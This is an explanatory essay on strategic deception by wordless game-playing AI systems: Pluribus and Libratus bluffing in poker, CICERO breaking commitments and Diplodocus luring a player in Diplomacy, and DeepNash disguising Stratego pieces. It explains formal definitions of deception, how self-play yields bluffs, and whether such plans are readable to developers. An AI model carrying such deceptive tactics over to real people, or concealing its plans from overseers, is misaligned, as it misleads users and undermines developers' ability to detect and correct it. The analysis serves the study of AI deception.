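# Strategic deception by game-playing AI systems that do not reason in words

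## What it means for a game-playing program to deceive

In a July 2019 video, the poker program Pluribus makes a large bet against professional players without holding the best cards, and wins the pot when they fold. Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the program, *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019), calls the play "a massive bluff".

Pluribus, a poker program, computes how often to bet, call or fold with each hand it might hold, then acts on those numbers. It cannot write a sentence such as "my cards are weak, so I will pretend". *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes similar cases in other programs that do not reason in sentences about what they are doing. One faked attacks in a computer war game, another feigned interest in a bargaining game, and a third betrayed its allies in the board game Diplomacy.

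That matters for the expectation that early cases of AI deception will be clumsy and that the systems will reveal their intent in words, so developers will notice the problem and correct it while it is still small.

The claim that deceptive systems will be clumsy is independent of the claim that they will be readable. If a system is clumsy, people catch it when an attempt fails, as when an opponent calls a bluff. If it is readable, developers can catch it even when an attempt succeeds, because the plan is in the record. Readability would therefore still protect developers after systems became skilled. What follows is about readability because that claim can be tested with wordless game programs, whereas their skill at a single game is little evidence of how clumsy the first deceptive general-purpose systems will be.

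### Policies, equilibria and self-play

Hidden information means facts that one player knows and another does not, such as cards held or troops out of sight. Chess has none, since both players see every piece, but poker has a lot, which allows players to bluff. A bluff is an action that suggests a stronger or different hidden position than the player has. A feint is a similar military tactic, in which a visible movement suggests an attack in one place while the real attack is planned elsewhere. In Diplomacy everyone can see the board, but players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, so the hidden information is what players have agreed with each other and what each is about to do.

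A program's policy is the rule, often a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A policy can be completely predictable, but in games with hidden information a good one usually uses a mixed strategy, which means it chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019), the paper that introduced Pluribus, uses the standard example of rock-paper-scissors. A player who picks each option a third of the time will at least tie on average, whatever the opponent does. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. A set of strategies with that property is called an equilibrium.

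Poker works the same way, with far more options. Facebook AI (2019) points out that opponents of a player who never bluffs would fold to every big bet, while a player who always bluffs would be too predictable and would lose a lot of money. How much a bet is worth therefore depends on how often the player makes it with weak cards and how often with strong ones. Pluribus first calculates how it would act with every hand it could be holding, then plays the action for the hand it has, so the same calculation produces both its bluffs and its honest bets. Darren Elias, one of the professionals who lost to Pluribus, called mixed strategies its major strength and said that humans try to do the same, but most cannot randomise consistently.

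Many programs also have a value function, a learned estimate of how well a player can expect to do from a given position. In chess, this estimate can depend on the position alone. In games with hidden information, such an estimate can mislead. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player chooses first but keeps the choice secret. If a program playing first looks one move ahead and assumes that the opponent will play each option a third of the time, rock, paper and scissors all have an expected value of zero, so always playing rock looks as good as anything else. But the opponent can switch to always playing paper, which makes rock worth minus one. A program that doesn't account for how an opponent could exploit its habits will play badly. In poker, accounting for this means bluffing some of the time.

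Pluribus trained by self-play, which means it improved by playing against copies of itself. It began by playing at random and gradually shifted towards the actions, and the probabilities of those actions, that did better against its earlier versions. Its training used no human games, so it had no human bluffs to copy. When Fortune (2017) asked how the makers of Libratus, an earlier poker program from the same university, had taught it to bluff, the magazine was told that bluffing is "not really programmed in". The developers supply the rules, and the algorithm returns a strategy that includes bluffs.

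Self-play has the strongest theoretical support in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. In these games, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average if the rules favour neither side, and some self-play methods are certain to approach one. This guarantee no longer holds with three or more players, and Brown and Sandholm instead defend Pluribus by its results against professionals. In games that reward cooperation, copies of a program can also settle on habits that human partners find baffling.

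### Two kinds of definition

Park and colleagues define deception functionally, as a regular pattern of behaviour that produces false beliefs in others and serves some end other than truth. The definition applies whether or not the system has beliefs or intentions. They chose it with risk in mind, and argue that the relevant test for that purpose is whether a system behaves in ways that people would call deceptive in a human.

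The older philosophical definitions ask for more. To deceive is to cause a false belief intentionally, without holding that belief oneself. Applied to a poker program this seems to raise an awkward question about machine minds, but there is a version that refers only to behaviour. Francis Rhys Ward and co-workers developed it within structural causal games, which are diagrams of a game showing chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows for what influences what. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition. One player deceives another about some claim if three conditions hold:

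- the deceiver intentionally causes the other player's decision;
- the other player believes the claim, and it is false;
- the deceiver does not believe it.

"Believes" and "intentionally" have technical meanings here. A player believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed it to be false. A player intends an outcome if the outcome explains its choice of policy, meaning it would accept another policy if the outcome were certain to happen anyway.

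Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a small war game that resembles a poker bet. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. The defender either stands its ground or retreats. An attacker sees this choice and decides whether to attack, which benefits the attacker only if the defender is weak. The defender earns 2 points if it is not attacked. It also earns 1 point for standing its ground when strong or retreating when weak.

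A weak defender that retreats reveals its weakness, is attacked and gets 1 point. If it stands its ground, the attacker holds off and the defender gets 2. So in equilibrium the defender always stands its ground, and the attacker attacks only a defender that retreats. The attacker has no reason to change, since holding off is the right decision nine times in ten.

When the defender is weak, the attacker holds off, as it would if it saw a strong defender. It would have attacked if it had seen a weak one, so by the definition it falsely believes the defender is strong. The condition on intention is also met, because the defender stands its ground to prevent the attack. If the attacker were certain to hold off anyway, a weak defender would retreat, since retreating would earn it 3 points and standing only 2. Nor does the defender believe that it is strong, because it stands its ground whichever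 type it is. All three conditions therefore hold, and they can be checked from the players' strategies and payoffs without finding a thought in the defender.

The Pluribus bet fits the same pattern, because its purpose is to make the professionals give up the hand. If they were certain to do so whatever the program did, a bet would win no more than a check (passing without betting), and the program would gain nothing by betting instead. This is an argument by analogy, though. Sahbane and colleagues ran their check on two toy games by going through every possible setting, and they warn that the method might become intractable on larger problems. Pluribus also plays without adapting to its opponents' habits, so a real test would require fixing the opponents' responses and recomputing its strategy.

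The functional definition needs different evidence because it describes a regular pattern. A single hand on video isn't enough; one would want many hands, or the policy itself, showing that the program regularly bets weak cards the way it bets strong ones, that opponents regularly misjudge those hands, and that the program wins chips as a result.

Both definitions require a false belief, which is a hard condition to apply to poker. Suppose that when a program makes a certain bet, it has strong cards two times in three and weak cards otherwise, and its opponent knows this. The opponent correctly believes that a strong hand is twice as likely as a weak one. When the cards are weak, the opponent may still fold a winning hand, but it's a stretch to say that the program caused a false belief. The causal definition avoids this problem by inferring belief from the decision to fold. If belief has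 to mean more than that, a poker bluff is a fairly weak example of deception, much weaker than a broken promise in Diplomacy.

Some writers would also object to the word "intention". *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025), a study of two learning methods on a small version of poker, describes bluffing as a by-product of optimal play, not psychological manipulation. That description is accurate and fits both definitions, since neither requires the program to represent anyone's psychology. As Park and colleagues explain in an appendix, philosophers disagree about whether real beliefs and goals need inner representations or only the right patterns of behaviour. The poker programs will not settle that question, but the answer does not affect whether developers could have foreseen the deception.

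On either approach, deception includes more than lying. A bet can deceive, but it can't be a lie because it asserts nothing. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, a study of Diplomacy games between people and Meta's program CICERO, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction for players who do talk. They note that some top players deceive without saying anything untrue. Because changes in belief are hard to measure, Wongkamjan and colleagues count only broken commitments, meaning promised moves that are missing from the player's final orders. A player can break a commitment by honest mistake, or by changing plans without telling anyone. They still class the unannounced change of plan as deception, because it leaves the other player with a wrong belief to act on. To apply a definition based on intention, we would first need to know what the player was planning when it made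 the promise.

### Three ways of being readable

A stated intent is a plan to deceive that the system itself writes out in readable words. If a language model wrote a private note before negotiating that it would promise England peace and then invade, a developer could find the note with a text search. Such notes are imperfect evidence because what a model writes about its reasons can be wrong. Park and colleagues describe experiments in which language models defended their answers with plausible arguments that left out the feature of the question that had actually influenced them.

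A logged plan is one that the system computes in a form that can be recorded and inspected, such as a list of moves, but does not express in words. CICERO routinely produces such lists. One for France might include moving a fleet to Portugal, an army from Burgundy to Marseilles and another from Marseilles to Piedmont. Over 24 games, Wongkamjan and colleagues saved 2,632 sets of planned moves directly from CICERO, whereas the human players had to type theirs in before each round of talks. To detect a deception, someone has to compare the planned moves with the messages CICERO sent at the time and find a mismatch.

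Sometimes there is no usable plan to inspect, and the deception is visible only as a pattern across many recorded actions. Diplodocus, a Meta program for a version of Diplomacy that forbids messages, illustrates this. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an account by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop CICERO, of a game he played as Austria against Diplodocus as Italy. Diplodocus moved into Austrian home territory, which players usually take as an act of war. It then built fleets, which Zijlstra read as a sign of goodwill, and repeatedly ordered its units to support his where the support had no tactical use. Zijlstra began to cooperate and left Austria slightly exposed. Diplodocus then launched a crippling attack.

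The support orders seemed to Zijlstra to be an offer of partnership. They may have worked as a lure, or the program may have favoured cooperation until an opening appeared. A single game can't show which explanation is right. Telling them apart would require comparing many games to see whether useless support orders tend to come before attacks, and whether the program still gives them when the other player can't respond.

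A logged plan is not always easy to distinguish from a pattern. Pluribus computes probabilities that its makers could save, so in a sense its bluffs are on record before they happen. But an entry meaning "bet this hand three times in ten" is recognisable as a bluff only when compared with the entries for strong hands, which show that the same bet usually signals a strong hand.

### Why a program that writes English belongs here

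CICERO does not choose its moves by reasoning in words, although it negotiates in fluent English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that it sent 5,277 messages to human players in 40 online games. Its language model only words the messages. A separate planner chooses the moves, using a value function that Meta trained by self-play without any dialogue.

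CICERO's planner gives the language model an intent, the set of moves planned for CICERO and the player it is addressing, and each message is conditioned on that intent. What other players write affects the planner only by changing its predictions of what they will do. CICERO never writes out reasons for a move before choosing it. All of its English is addressed to other players, so a developer looking for a plan to betray one of them would have to look in the lists of moves.

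## Poker programs that bluff

A very small version of poker is enough to show where bluffing comes from. Players A and B compete for a pot of 1 chip. A is equally likely to hold a hand that is certain to win or one that is certain to lose, and only A knows which. A can check or bet 1 chip. If A checks, the players show their cards and the better hand takes the pot. If A bets, B can fold, which gives A the pot, or call by adding 1 chip, and then the better hand takes all 3.

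Suppose A bets only the winning hands. Once B notices, B folds to every bet. A then wins 1 chip with a winning hand and nothing with a losing one, an average of 0.50 chips per hand. A winning hand could win another chip if B called, but B has no reason to call.

### Why A bets half the losing hands

If A also bets some losing hands, some share *q* of A's bets are bluffs. If B calls a bluff, B gains 2 chips (the pot and A's bet). If B calls a winning hand, B loses 1. Calling is therefore worth 2*q* − (1 − *q*), or 3*q* − 1, on average, and folding is worth 0. B should always call when *q* is above one third and always fold when it is below. At exactly one third, B does equally well either way. A bets every winning hand, so bluffs make up a third of the bets when A bets half of the losing hands.

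The same reasoning, applied to A's choice, gives the probability that B calls. With a losing hand, A gets 0 by checking. A bluff wins the pot of 1 if B folds and loses 1 if B calls. If B calls with probability *c*, a bluff is worth 1 − 2*c* on average, which equals the value of checking when *c* is one half.

The equilibrium has to make both players indifferent, because nothing else is stable. If B always folded, A would bluff with every losing hand. B would then start calling every bet, A would stop bluffing, and B would go back to folding. In this game, the cycle stops only when A bets half the losing hands and B calls half the bets, because then neither player can gain by changing strategy.

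At that point a winning hand always earns A the pot and, half the time, B's extra chip, for an average of 1.5 chips. A losing hand averages 0 whether A bluffs or checks. A therefore averages 0.75 chips across the two hands, up from 0.50 without bluffs. Since the bluffs earn nothing on average against this B, the extra quarter of a chip comes from the winning hands, which earn more because the possibility of a bluff keeps B from folding to every bet.

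Bluffing with more than half of the losing hands would not help A. If A bets a share *b* of the losing hands and B responds as well as possible, A's take is 0.5 + *b*/2 when *b* is at most one half and 1 − *b*/2 when *b* is larger. It peaks at 0.75 and falls back to 0.50 if A always bluffs.

Matt Hawrilenko, a former poker professional, solved the same game for any pot size in a guest lecture at MIT. With a pot of *p* and a bet of 1, B should call with probability *p*/(*p* + 1), and A should make 1/(*p* + 1) bluffs for every bet with a winning hand. For a pot of 1, both values are one half. For a pot of 2, B calls two thirds of the time and A bluffs with a third of the losing hands. A should bluff less as the pot grows because B has more to protect and so calls more often, though Hawrilenko admitted that he had at first expected the opposite.

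### How a program arrives at the same numbers

A program can find these frequencies without doing the algebra. The simplest method is regret matching. "Regret" here is a technical name for a number, the amount by which one action would have done better than what the program actually did. The method repeats four steps:

1. Take the current probabilities for both players.
2. For each action, compute what it would earn against the other player's current strategy, and subtract what the player's current mix earns. The difference is the action's regret for that round.
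3. Add it to a running total for that action.
4. In the next round, choose actions in proportion to their positive totals. If no total is positive, choose at random.

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) extends this to games in which a player makes several decisions in a row. It keeps separate regret totals for each situation a player can face, as defined by the cards the player can see and the betting so far. It weights each regret by the probability that the deal and the other players' choices lead to that situation. The weight leaves out the probability of the player's own earlier choices, as if the player had been trying to get there. This counterfactual assumption lets the program learn about situations that its current strategy avoids.

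The first eight rounds of CFR on the small game look like this. Both players start by choosing at random, so A also bets only half of the winning hands in round 1. From round 2 on, A bets all of them.

| Round | Losing hands A bets | Bets B calls | Value of a bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.00 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
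| 6 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 7 | 0.67 | 0 | +1 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0 | +1 |

In round 1 half of all bets are bluffs, which makes calling profitable, so B calls every bet in round 2. Every bluff then loses a chip, and by round 3 the bluffing has stopped. B now loses every call, because every bet comes from a winning hand. B's total for folding overtakes its total for calling, and by round 5 B has stopped calling.

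A bluff would now succeed every time. A's running total for betting a losing hand, which was −1.5 after round 3, rises to −1, 0 and then 1 over the next three rounds. The total for checking has stayed at 0.5, so in round 7 A bets losing hands with probability 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds. A has started bluffing again, using only the payoffs and the rule for updating the totals.

The probabilities in single rounds keep swinging. Because A is bluffing every time, B starts to call again in round 11, and A later stops bluffing for a while. The averages over all rounds do settle, but slowly. After 20 rounds, A has bluffed with 57 percent of losing hands on average and B has called 60 percent of bets. After 30 rounds, the figures are 38 and 53 percent, still not very close to the equilibrium value of one half for each. But CFR is one of the self-play methods whose averages are guaranteed to approach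 an equilibrium in a two-player game like this one, as Brown and Sandholm explain. The small game has only one equilibrium, so both averages must approach one half.

### Libratus

Real poker is far too large for a table of this kind. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, where players can bet any amount up to all their chips, has about 10^161 decision points. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus to play it. Brown and Sandholm (2017) describes the program and calls bluffing "a necessary feature" of any competitive poker strategy.

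Libratus first solved a simplified game. Brown and Sandholm grouped similar hands and left out most bet sizes, since a bet of $101 differs little from one of $100. They then ran a version of CFR that samples possible hands instead of working through all of them. In each simulated hand, one player tries every available action and updates its regrets while the opponent plays from its current probabilities. Later in training, the algorithm mostly skips actions with very negative regret, which makes it about three times as fast. This produced a rough strategy for the whole game, which they call the blueprint.

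During a match, Libratus followed the blueprint in the early betting and computed a more detailed strategy once a hand reached its third betting round. This is difficult because the right way to play one part of a poker hand depends on parts that are never reached. Brown and Sandholm show this with a coin game. One player sees how a coin landed and can either sell it or play on. Selling heads earns 50 cents and selling tails costs 50 cents. If the player plays on, the opponent guesses the side, winning a dollar from the player if right and losing a dollar to the player if wrong. The opponent should guess heads a quarter of the time. If the two sale prices are swapped, the opponent should guess heads three quarters of the time, even though the rules for guessing are the same. Likewise, a poker player can't work out how often to bluff on the last card by considering only that part of the hand.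 Libratus therefore made each detailed solution fit within the blueprint.

In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four specialists in two-player poker, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou. The conditions favoured the humans. They shared a prize pool of $200,000, could think for as long as they liked, and received every hand history in the evening, including the cards Libratus had folded. They studied the hands with software and worked together to find weaknesses. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers used each deal twice, with a human holding Libratus's cards the second time.

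Poker researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is a compulsory bet, set at $100 in this match. Libratus won by 147 of these units, or $14.70 a hand, and beat each of its four opponents individually. The p-value was 0.0002, which corresponds to a standard error of roughly 40 units, so there is little doubt that Libratus was the stronger side.

The humans found weak spots, mostly by trying bet sizes that the blueprint lacked. Each night Libratus computed responses to up to three of the sizes they had used most. It did little to model the opponents or exploit their habits, because a player who departs from equilibrium to exploit someone else becomes exploitable too. Its bluffs therefore did not depend on an estimate of how likely a particular opponent was to fold.

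### Pluribus

Pluribus, the 2019 successor, plays six-player poker. CFR is not guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium with that many players, so the evidence that Pluribus plays well comes from its results against people.

Training Pluribus's blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, which Brown and Sandholm estimate would cost about $144 in cloud computing. Libratus had used about 12 million core hours by its makers' count, and 15 million according to Carnegie Mellon University, but those totals cover more than training. A fairer comparison is with the roughly 3 million core hours used for Libratus's blueprints, about 240 times as many as Pluribus's took.

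Six-player poker became feasible mainly because of a new kind of search. Whenever Libratus searched, it solved to the end of the hand. Pluribus looks only part of the way ahead and assumes that each player will then follow one of four strategies: the blueprint, or a version of it that leans towards folding, calling or raising. This keeps Pluribus from bluffing too much or too little, because opponents in the search could do better by calling more if it bluffed too often and by folding more if it bet only strong hands.

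Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats. In the first, five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13 who had each won at least $1 million, played 10,000 hands against one copy of the program over 12 days. Pluribus won 48 units a hand, with a standard error of 25. This figure is corrected for luck. When the program receives very good cards, for instance, the correction subtracts a baseline from its winnings (Facebook, 2019).

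The evidence that Pluribus was better than its opponents is not overwhelming, because its estimated win rate is less than two standard errors from zero. The reported p-value of 0.028 comes from a one-tailed test, which checks only for a difference in Pluribus's favor. A two-tailed test would give about 0.056. The exact win rate also deserves little weight, because a few hands can change it noticeably. The players went 13 hands over the planned 10,000, and *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) reports that including those hands would have raised the win rate from 47.7 to 50.9.

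The second format put one human at a table with five copies of Pluribus. Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias played 5,000 hands each and lost an average of 32 units a hand between them (standard error 15). Elias lost 40 (standard error 22) and Ferguson 25 (standard error 20). Facebook later added Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best player in the world at this form of poker. He lost 5 units a hand (standard error 10), so he may well have been Pluribus's equal. Together, the tests support the claim that Pluribus was better than most of these professionals, but they give much weaker support to the claim that no human could match it.

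The professionals mostly commented on how little they could infer from its bets. Ferguson told Facebook that it was "really hard to pin him down on any kind of hand." Michael Gagliano saw plays that humans "simply are not making at all," particularly in bet size. Jason Les, who had also faced Libratus, told Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table* that he had tried and failed to find a way to exploit this program.

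Professionals consider it a mistake to end one betting round with a call and then open the next with a bet, but Pluribus did this far more often than they do. Its play was closer to theirs on "limping", which means just matching the big blind instead of raising or folding. Pluribus limped early in self-play but gradually stopped in nearly every position. The same process of totaling regret seems to have eliminated the limps while preserving the bluffs.

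Park and colleagues mistakenly write in their survey that the ability to misrepresent its hand helped Pluribus become the first AI system with superhuman performance in "heads-up" no-limit hold'em. Heads-up means two players, and Libratus achieved that result two years before Pluribus achieved superhuman performance in the six-player game. Park and colleagues repeat the sentence in a later version of the survey. The error doesn't affect their point that poker programs bluff, since both programs do.

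### Poker programs in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, researchers had already built programs that beat professionals at hold'em. *Heads up limit poker is solved* (2017), which first appeared in 2015, presents a strategy for the simpler two-player game with fixed bet sizes that is close enough to equilibrium to count as a solution. Hawrilenko, who had made his living at that game, told his MIT audience that the solution was sad for him.

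Researchers now more often use poker for small experiments, such as the 2025 study of bluffing in Leduc hold'em, a miniature version of the game. Ambitious work on hidden information has spread to other games. *Scalable decision-making for games of imperfect information* describes Ataraxos, a group of programs that play Stratego and the card games Hanabi and dou dizhu.

Professional players use programs called solvers to work out how many bluffs to mix with their good hands, according to a commenter on *Let's Read*, a plain-language guide to the Pluribus paper. The players still have to tell the solver which hands each side is likely to hold and which bet sizes to consider, so the quality of its answers depends on those guesses. Pluribus itself is not available to them. Brown and Sandholm published an outline of its algorithms but kept the code private because people play poker for money.

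### Does an equilibrium bluff deceive anyone?

The small game also gives a good objection to calling any of this deception. In equilibrium, B correctly believes that one bet in three is a bluff, and folding isn't a mistake, because calling and folding are worth the same on average.

B knows how often A bluffs, but a bluff can still lead B to the wrong decision in a particular hand. Before A acts, B puts the probability that A holds a losing hand at one half. After A bets, B lowers it to one third. If A is bluffing, the bet has moved B further from the truth. Half the time B then folds and gives up a pot it would have won by calling, although it would have called if it had seen A's cards.

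This answers only part of the objection, because A's other actions move B towards the truth. When A bets with a winning hand, B's probability for that hand rises from one half to two thirds, and when A checks, B knows for certain that A has a losing hand. Averaged over all deals, the probability B gives to A's actual hand rises from one half to two thirds when A acts. If A never bluffed, it would rise to 1. A's betting as a whole therefore leaves B better informed than before, but less well informed than honest betting would, which seems better described as concealment than deception.

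A's profit doesn't depend on fooling B, either. As long as A bluffs with half the losing hands, A wins 0.75 on average whether B always folds, always calls or does anything in between. Hawrilenko quotes his friend Jerrod Ankenman making a similar point, that a player with a truly optimal strategy could write it down and hand it to an opponent, who still couldn't beat it. In this respect, such bluffing differs from most lies, which would stop working if the liar disclosed them in advance.

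Brown told Popular Science that Pluribus is "focused on playing a strategy that's unpredictable." According to the article, the program treats bluffing as a way to make an opponent fold, not as a lie. These accounts give bluffing different purposes, and each can be right in the small game. If B always folds, A's extra quarter of a chip comes from pots won by bluffing. If B always calls, it comes from the calls B makes when A has a winning hand, and the bluffs lose chips.

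Each successful bluff is still deception under the causal definition. The functional definition is harder to satisfy, because an opponent who knows the player's equilibrium strategy has no false belief about the pattern of play, even though a bluff can still mislead them about a particular hand.

Unlike B, the professionals who faced Pluribus had to estimate how often it bluffed, using a few thousand hands and facing bet sizes they rarely saw from humans. Some of them probably overestimated or underestimated its bluffing in certain situations, and those would be false beliefs in the ordinary sense. Pluribus did nothing specifically to encourage or exploit such errors, since its strategy stayed the same whoever was playing. A strong fixed strategy can still profit from them, because in full-scale poker, unlike the small game, many wrong responses to an equilibrium strategy lose money.

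How much of Pluribus's winnings came from such errors is unknown, because its win rate covers every kind of play. Researchers could find out by asking the professionals, after each large bet, how likely they thought a bluff was, and comparing their answers with the probabilities Pluribus had computed for making that bet with each hand it might have held. If the two agreed, its bluffs would be little more than concealment. If the professionals consistently erred in the same direction and lost money as a result, the bluffs would also fit the functional definition.

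## Stratego programs that disguise their pieces

Stratego is a two-player board wargame in which players can see where the opponent's pieces stand but not what they are. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the nearest four rows of a 10-by-10 board. Players take turns moving one piece, usually by one square. A player attacks by moving onto an enemy piece. Both ranks are then revealed, and the lower-ranked piece leaves the board, or both do if the ranks are equal. Capturing the enemy Flag wins the game.

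Most pieces have a number from 2 to 10. Each side has only one 10, which beats every other numbered piece. The Spy is the weakest piece that can move, but it captures the 10 if it attacks first. The eight 2s, called Scouts, can cross any number of empty squares in a straight line. The Flag and the six Bombs never move.

Under these rules, a piece's moves can reveal what it is. A piece that has moved can't be a Bomb or the Flag, and one that has crossed several squares at once must be a Scout. An opponent has to guess the rest from how a piece behaves. One that chases an 8 is probably a 9 or a 10, and one that approaches a known 10 may be the Spy. A player bluffs by moving a piece as if it were a different one.

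### DeepNash

Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced DeepMind's program DeepNash. The methods that had worked in poker were hard to apply to Stratego. A player can set up the pieces in about 10^66 ways, whereas hold'em has only about a thousand possible pairs of cards, so a Stratego program cannot consider every setup the opponent might have. Methods that store regrets in a table, such as counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), had been used on games with up to about 10^14 distinct situations, far fewer than Stratego has.

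DeepNash picks its moves with a neural network and almost no search. The network takes in DeepNash's own pieces, the public information about both sides' pieces, and the last 40 moves. It outputs a probability for each available action and an estimate of how well the game is going. It never explicitly estimates what each of the opponent's hidden pieces is.

Self-play has a known problem in games like this. In the small poker game, the probabilities in single rounds kept swinging, and only their averages settled. Averaging is easy with a table, but with neural networks it means storing every earlier version or training another network to approximate the average. DeepNash's method, Regularized Nash Dynamics, is meant to make the latest policy settle instead. It repeats three steps:

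1. Choose a reference policy and alter the game's rewards. A player pays a penalty for choosing an action more often than the reference policy does, and the opponent receives what the player pays.
2. Train in the altered game, raising the probability of actions that do better than the policy's average and lowering the rest. The penalty damps the swings, so play settles at a fixed point.
3. Make that fixed point the new reference policy and go back to step 1.

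The penalty for action *a* is *η* log(*π*(*a*)/*π*′(*a*)), where *π* is the player's policy and *π*′ is the reference policy. DeepNash used *η* = 0.2, so if the player chooses an action twice as often as the reference policy does, the penalty is about 0.14, compared with a reward of 1 for a win. The player receives a bonus for actions it chooses less often than the reference policy does.

Perolat and colleagues demonstrate the method on matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails and one of them wins if the choices match. In equilibrium, both choose heads half the time. They start with a reference policy of 99.9 percent heads for both players. At the first fixed point, the players choose heads 90 and 26 percent of the time. Repeating the calculation gives 47 and 39 percent, then 48 and 50, and after a fourth round both are at 50 to the nearest percent. The sequence provably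 reaches an equilibrium when each step is calculated exactly, as it is here. In Stratego, a network approximates each step over some 5.5 billion games, and the evidence that the method works is DeepNash's results.

DeepNash won at least 97 percent of its games against each of eight existing Stratego programs. In April 2022 it played 50 ranked games against people on Gravon, an online games site, and won 42 of them. That put it third in the site's rankings for the year and for all time.

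*Scalable decision-making for games of imperfect information*, which describes the later program Ataraxos, gives reasons to discount the Gravon result. Most strong players had left Gravon by then, and the site's final 2022 ranking lists only 25 people. The opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. DeepNash was an expert player but not a superhuman one. At the 2023 world championship, it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including losses to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it.

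### Three bluffs

Perolat and colleagues illustrate DeepNash's bluffing with three situations from its Gravon games. In one, DeepNash chased an 8 with a hidden Scout. The opponent apparently mistook the Scout for the 10, led it next to their Spy and attacked with the Spy, which lost because a Scout outranks it.

In another game, DeepNash moved its real 10, and the opponent attacked it with an 8 whose rank was already known and lost the 8. The opponent seems to have suspected a weaker piece pretending to be strong, possibly a Spy heading for the opponent's own 10. Perolat and colleagues call this a negative bluff, meaning that a strong piece passes for a weak one. But the 10 may have moved as a 10 normally would. If so, the closer parallel in poker is a large bet with a winning hand, which an opponent calls because some large bets are bluffs.

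In the remaining, more elaborate example, DeepNash moved a hidden Scout close to the opponent's 10, as a player would move a Spy. A few moves later, its 7 captured a 5, which gained a piece and also stopped the 5 from capturing the Scout and exposing it.

Perolat and colleagues write that DeepNash was "pretending", but they explain that they are describing its play as a human observer might naturally interpret it. The opponents' beliefs are also inferred from their moves. These games were selected, and DeepNash often chooses at random among several moves, so a Scout could occasionally chase an 8 over 50 games even if DeepNash had no general tendency to use Scouts that way.

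### Why movement stops revealing rank

Suppose a hidden piece starts chasing an 8, and the opponent has narrowed it down to the 10 or one of two Scouts. Before the chase, the three are equally likely, so the chance of a 10 is 33 percent. If the 10 would chase 90 percent of the time, the table shows how likely the opponent should now think a 10 is, depending on how often a Scout would do the same.

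| How often a Scout would chase | Chance that the chaser is the 10 |
|---|---|
| Never | 100% |
| 2 times in 10 | 69% |
| 9 times in 10 | 33% |

If Scouts never chase, a chase identifies the piece as the 10. If they chase as often as the 10 does, the opponent learns nothing from a chase, so the behavior conceals the Scout without changing the opponent's estimate of what it is. A Scout misleads the opponent when Scouts chase sometimes, but less often than the 10 does, because a chase then still suggests a 10.

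Self-play can produce the disguise for the same reason it produces bluffs in poker. If the policy always moved its strong pieces in a recognisable way, the opposing copy would learn to avoid them, and the policy would then start to win games by moving a few weak pieces the same way.

DeepNash moved its strong pieces back and forth to threaten a weaker piece whose rank was known, so often that DeepMind limited the behaviour because it annoyed human opponents. A Scout that harasses an 8 in the same way looks like a strong piece. To keep up the disguise, however, the Scout must advance one square at a time and give up its long move.

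Two games give better evidence that DeepNash had learned the value of hidden ranks in general. In one, it had lost a 7 and an 8, but the opponent didn't know the rank of any of DeepNash's remaining pieces, and only two of them had moved. The opponent's 10, 9, one 8 and two 7s were all exposed. DeepNash's value function estimated its chance of winning at around 70 percent, and DeepNash won. In the other game, it could have taken a 6 with its hidden 9, but its policy assigned that capture zero probability. Perolat and colleagues think this was probably because the capture would have exposed the 9.

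Self-play may have taught DeepNash to bluff, but a hand-written rule helped keep its bluffs consistent. A hidden piece that stands beside a known 10 and doesn't attack is probably not the Spy, and a program that doesn't track this may keep using the piece as a fake Spy after the opponent has stopped believing the bluff. DeepNash's network received too little of the game's history to track such things reliably. DeepMind therefore added the rule, which eliminates the ranks a piece would have revealed by attacking, for both DeepNash's pieces and the opponent's. Perolat and colleagues observed that it helped mostly by tracking what the human could know about DeepNash's pieces, which prevented some "inconsistent bluffing".

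### A test that changes the hidden rank

To test whether the Scout's chase was part of a pattern, researchers could take a position where a hidden Scout can chase an 8, swap the Scout with the hidden 10 elsewhere on the board, and compare the probability of the chase before and after. The opponent would see the same board and the same past moves in both cases. If the policy chases with the Scout nearly as often as with the 10, the move reveals little about rank. If it chases with the 10 but almost never with the Scout, the Gravon example was probably a fluke.

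The positions would have to be chosen by a rule fixed in advance, because picking the ones where a bluff worked would bring back the original problem. The swap must also fit the piece's history, so a piece that has moved more than one square in a turn must remain a Scout. Moving the 10 also changes which other pieces it protects, and only averaging over many positions and swaps would separate that effect from the effect of the disguise.

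A policy that ignored rank would also pass this test. To show that the chase depends on the opponent's ignorance, researchers could leave the Scout where it is and change the network's input to mark the Scout's rank as known to the opponent. This is a small change, because DeepNash's input has separate entries for what a piece is and for what the opponent can know about it. Once the opponent knows the piece is a Scout, it has little to gain by chasing an 8, which would capture it. If the chase disappeared, that would be good evidence for the causal definition's intention condition, because the policy would make the move only when it could affect what the opponent believes.

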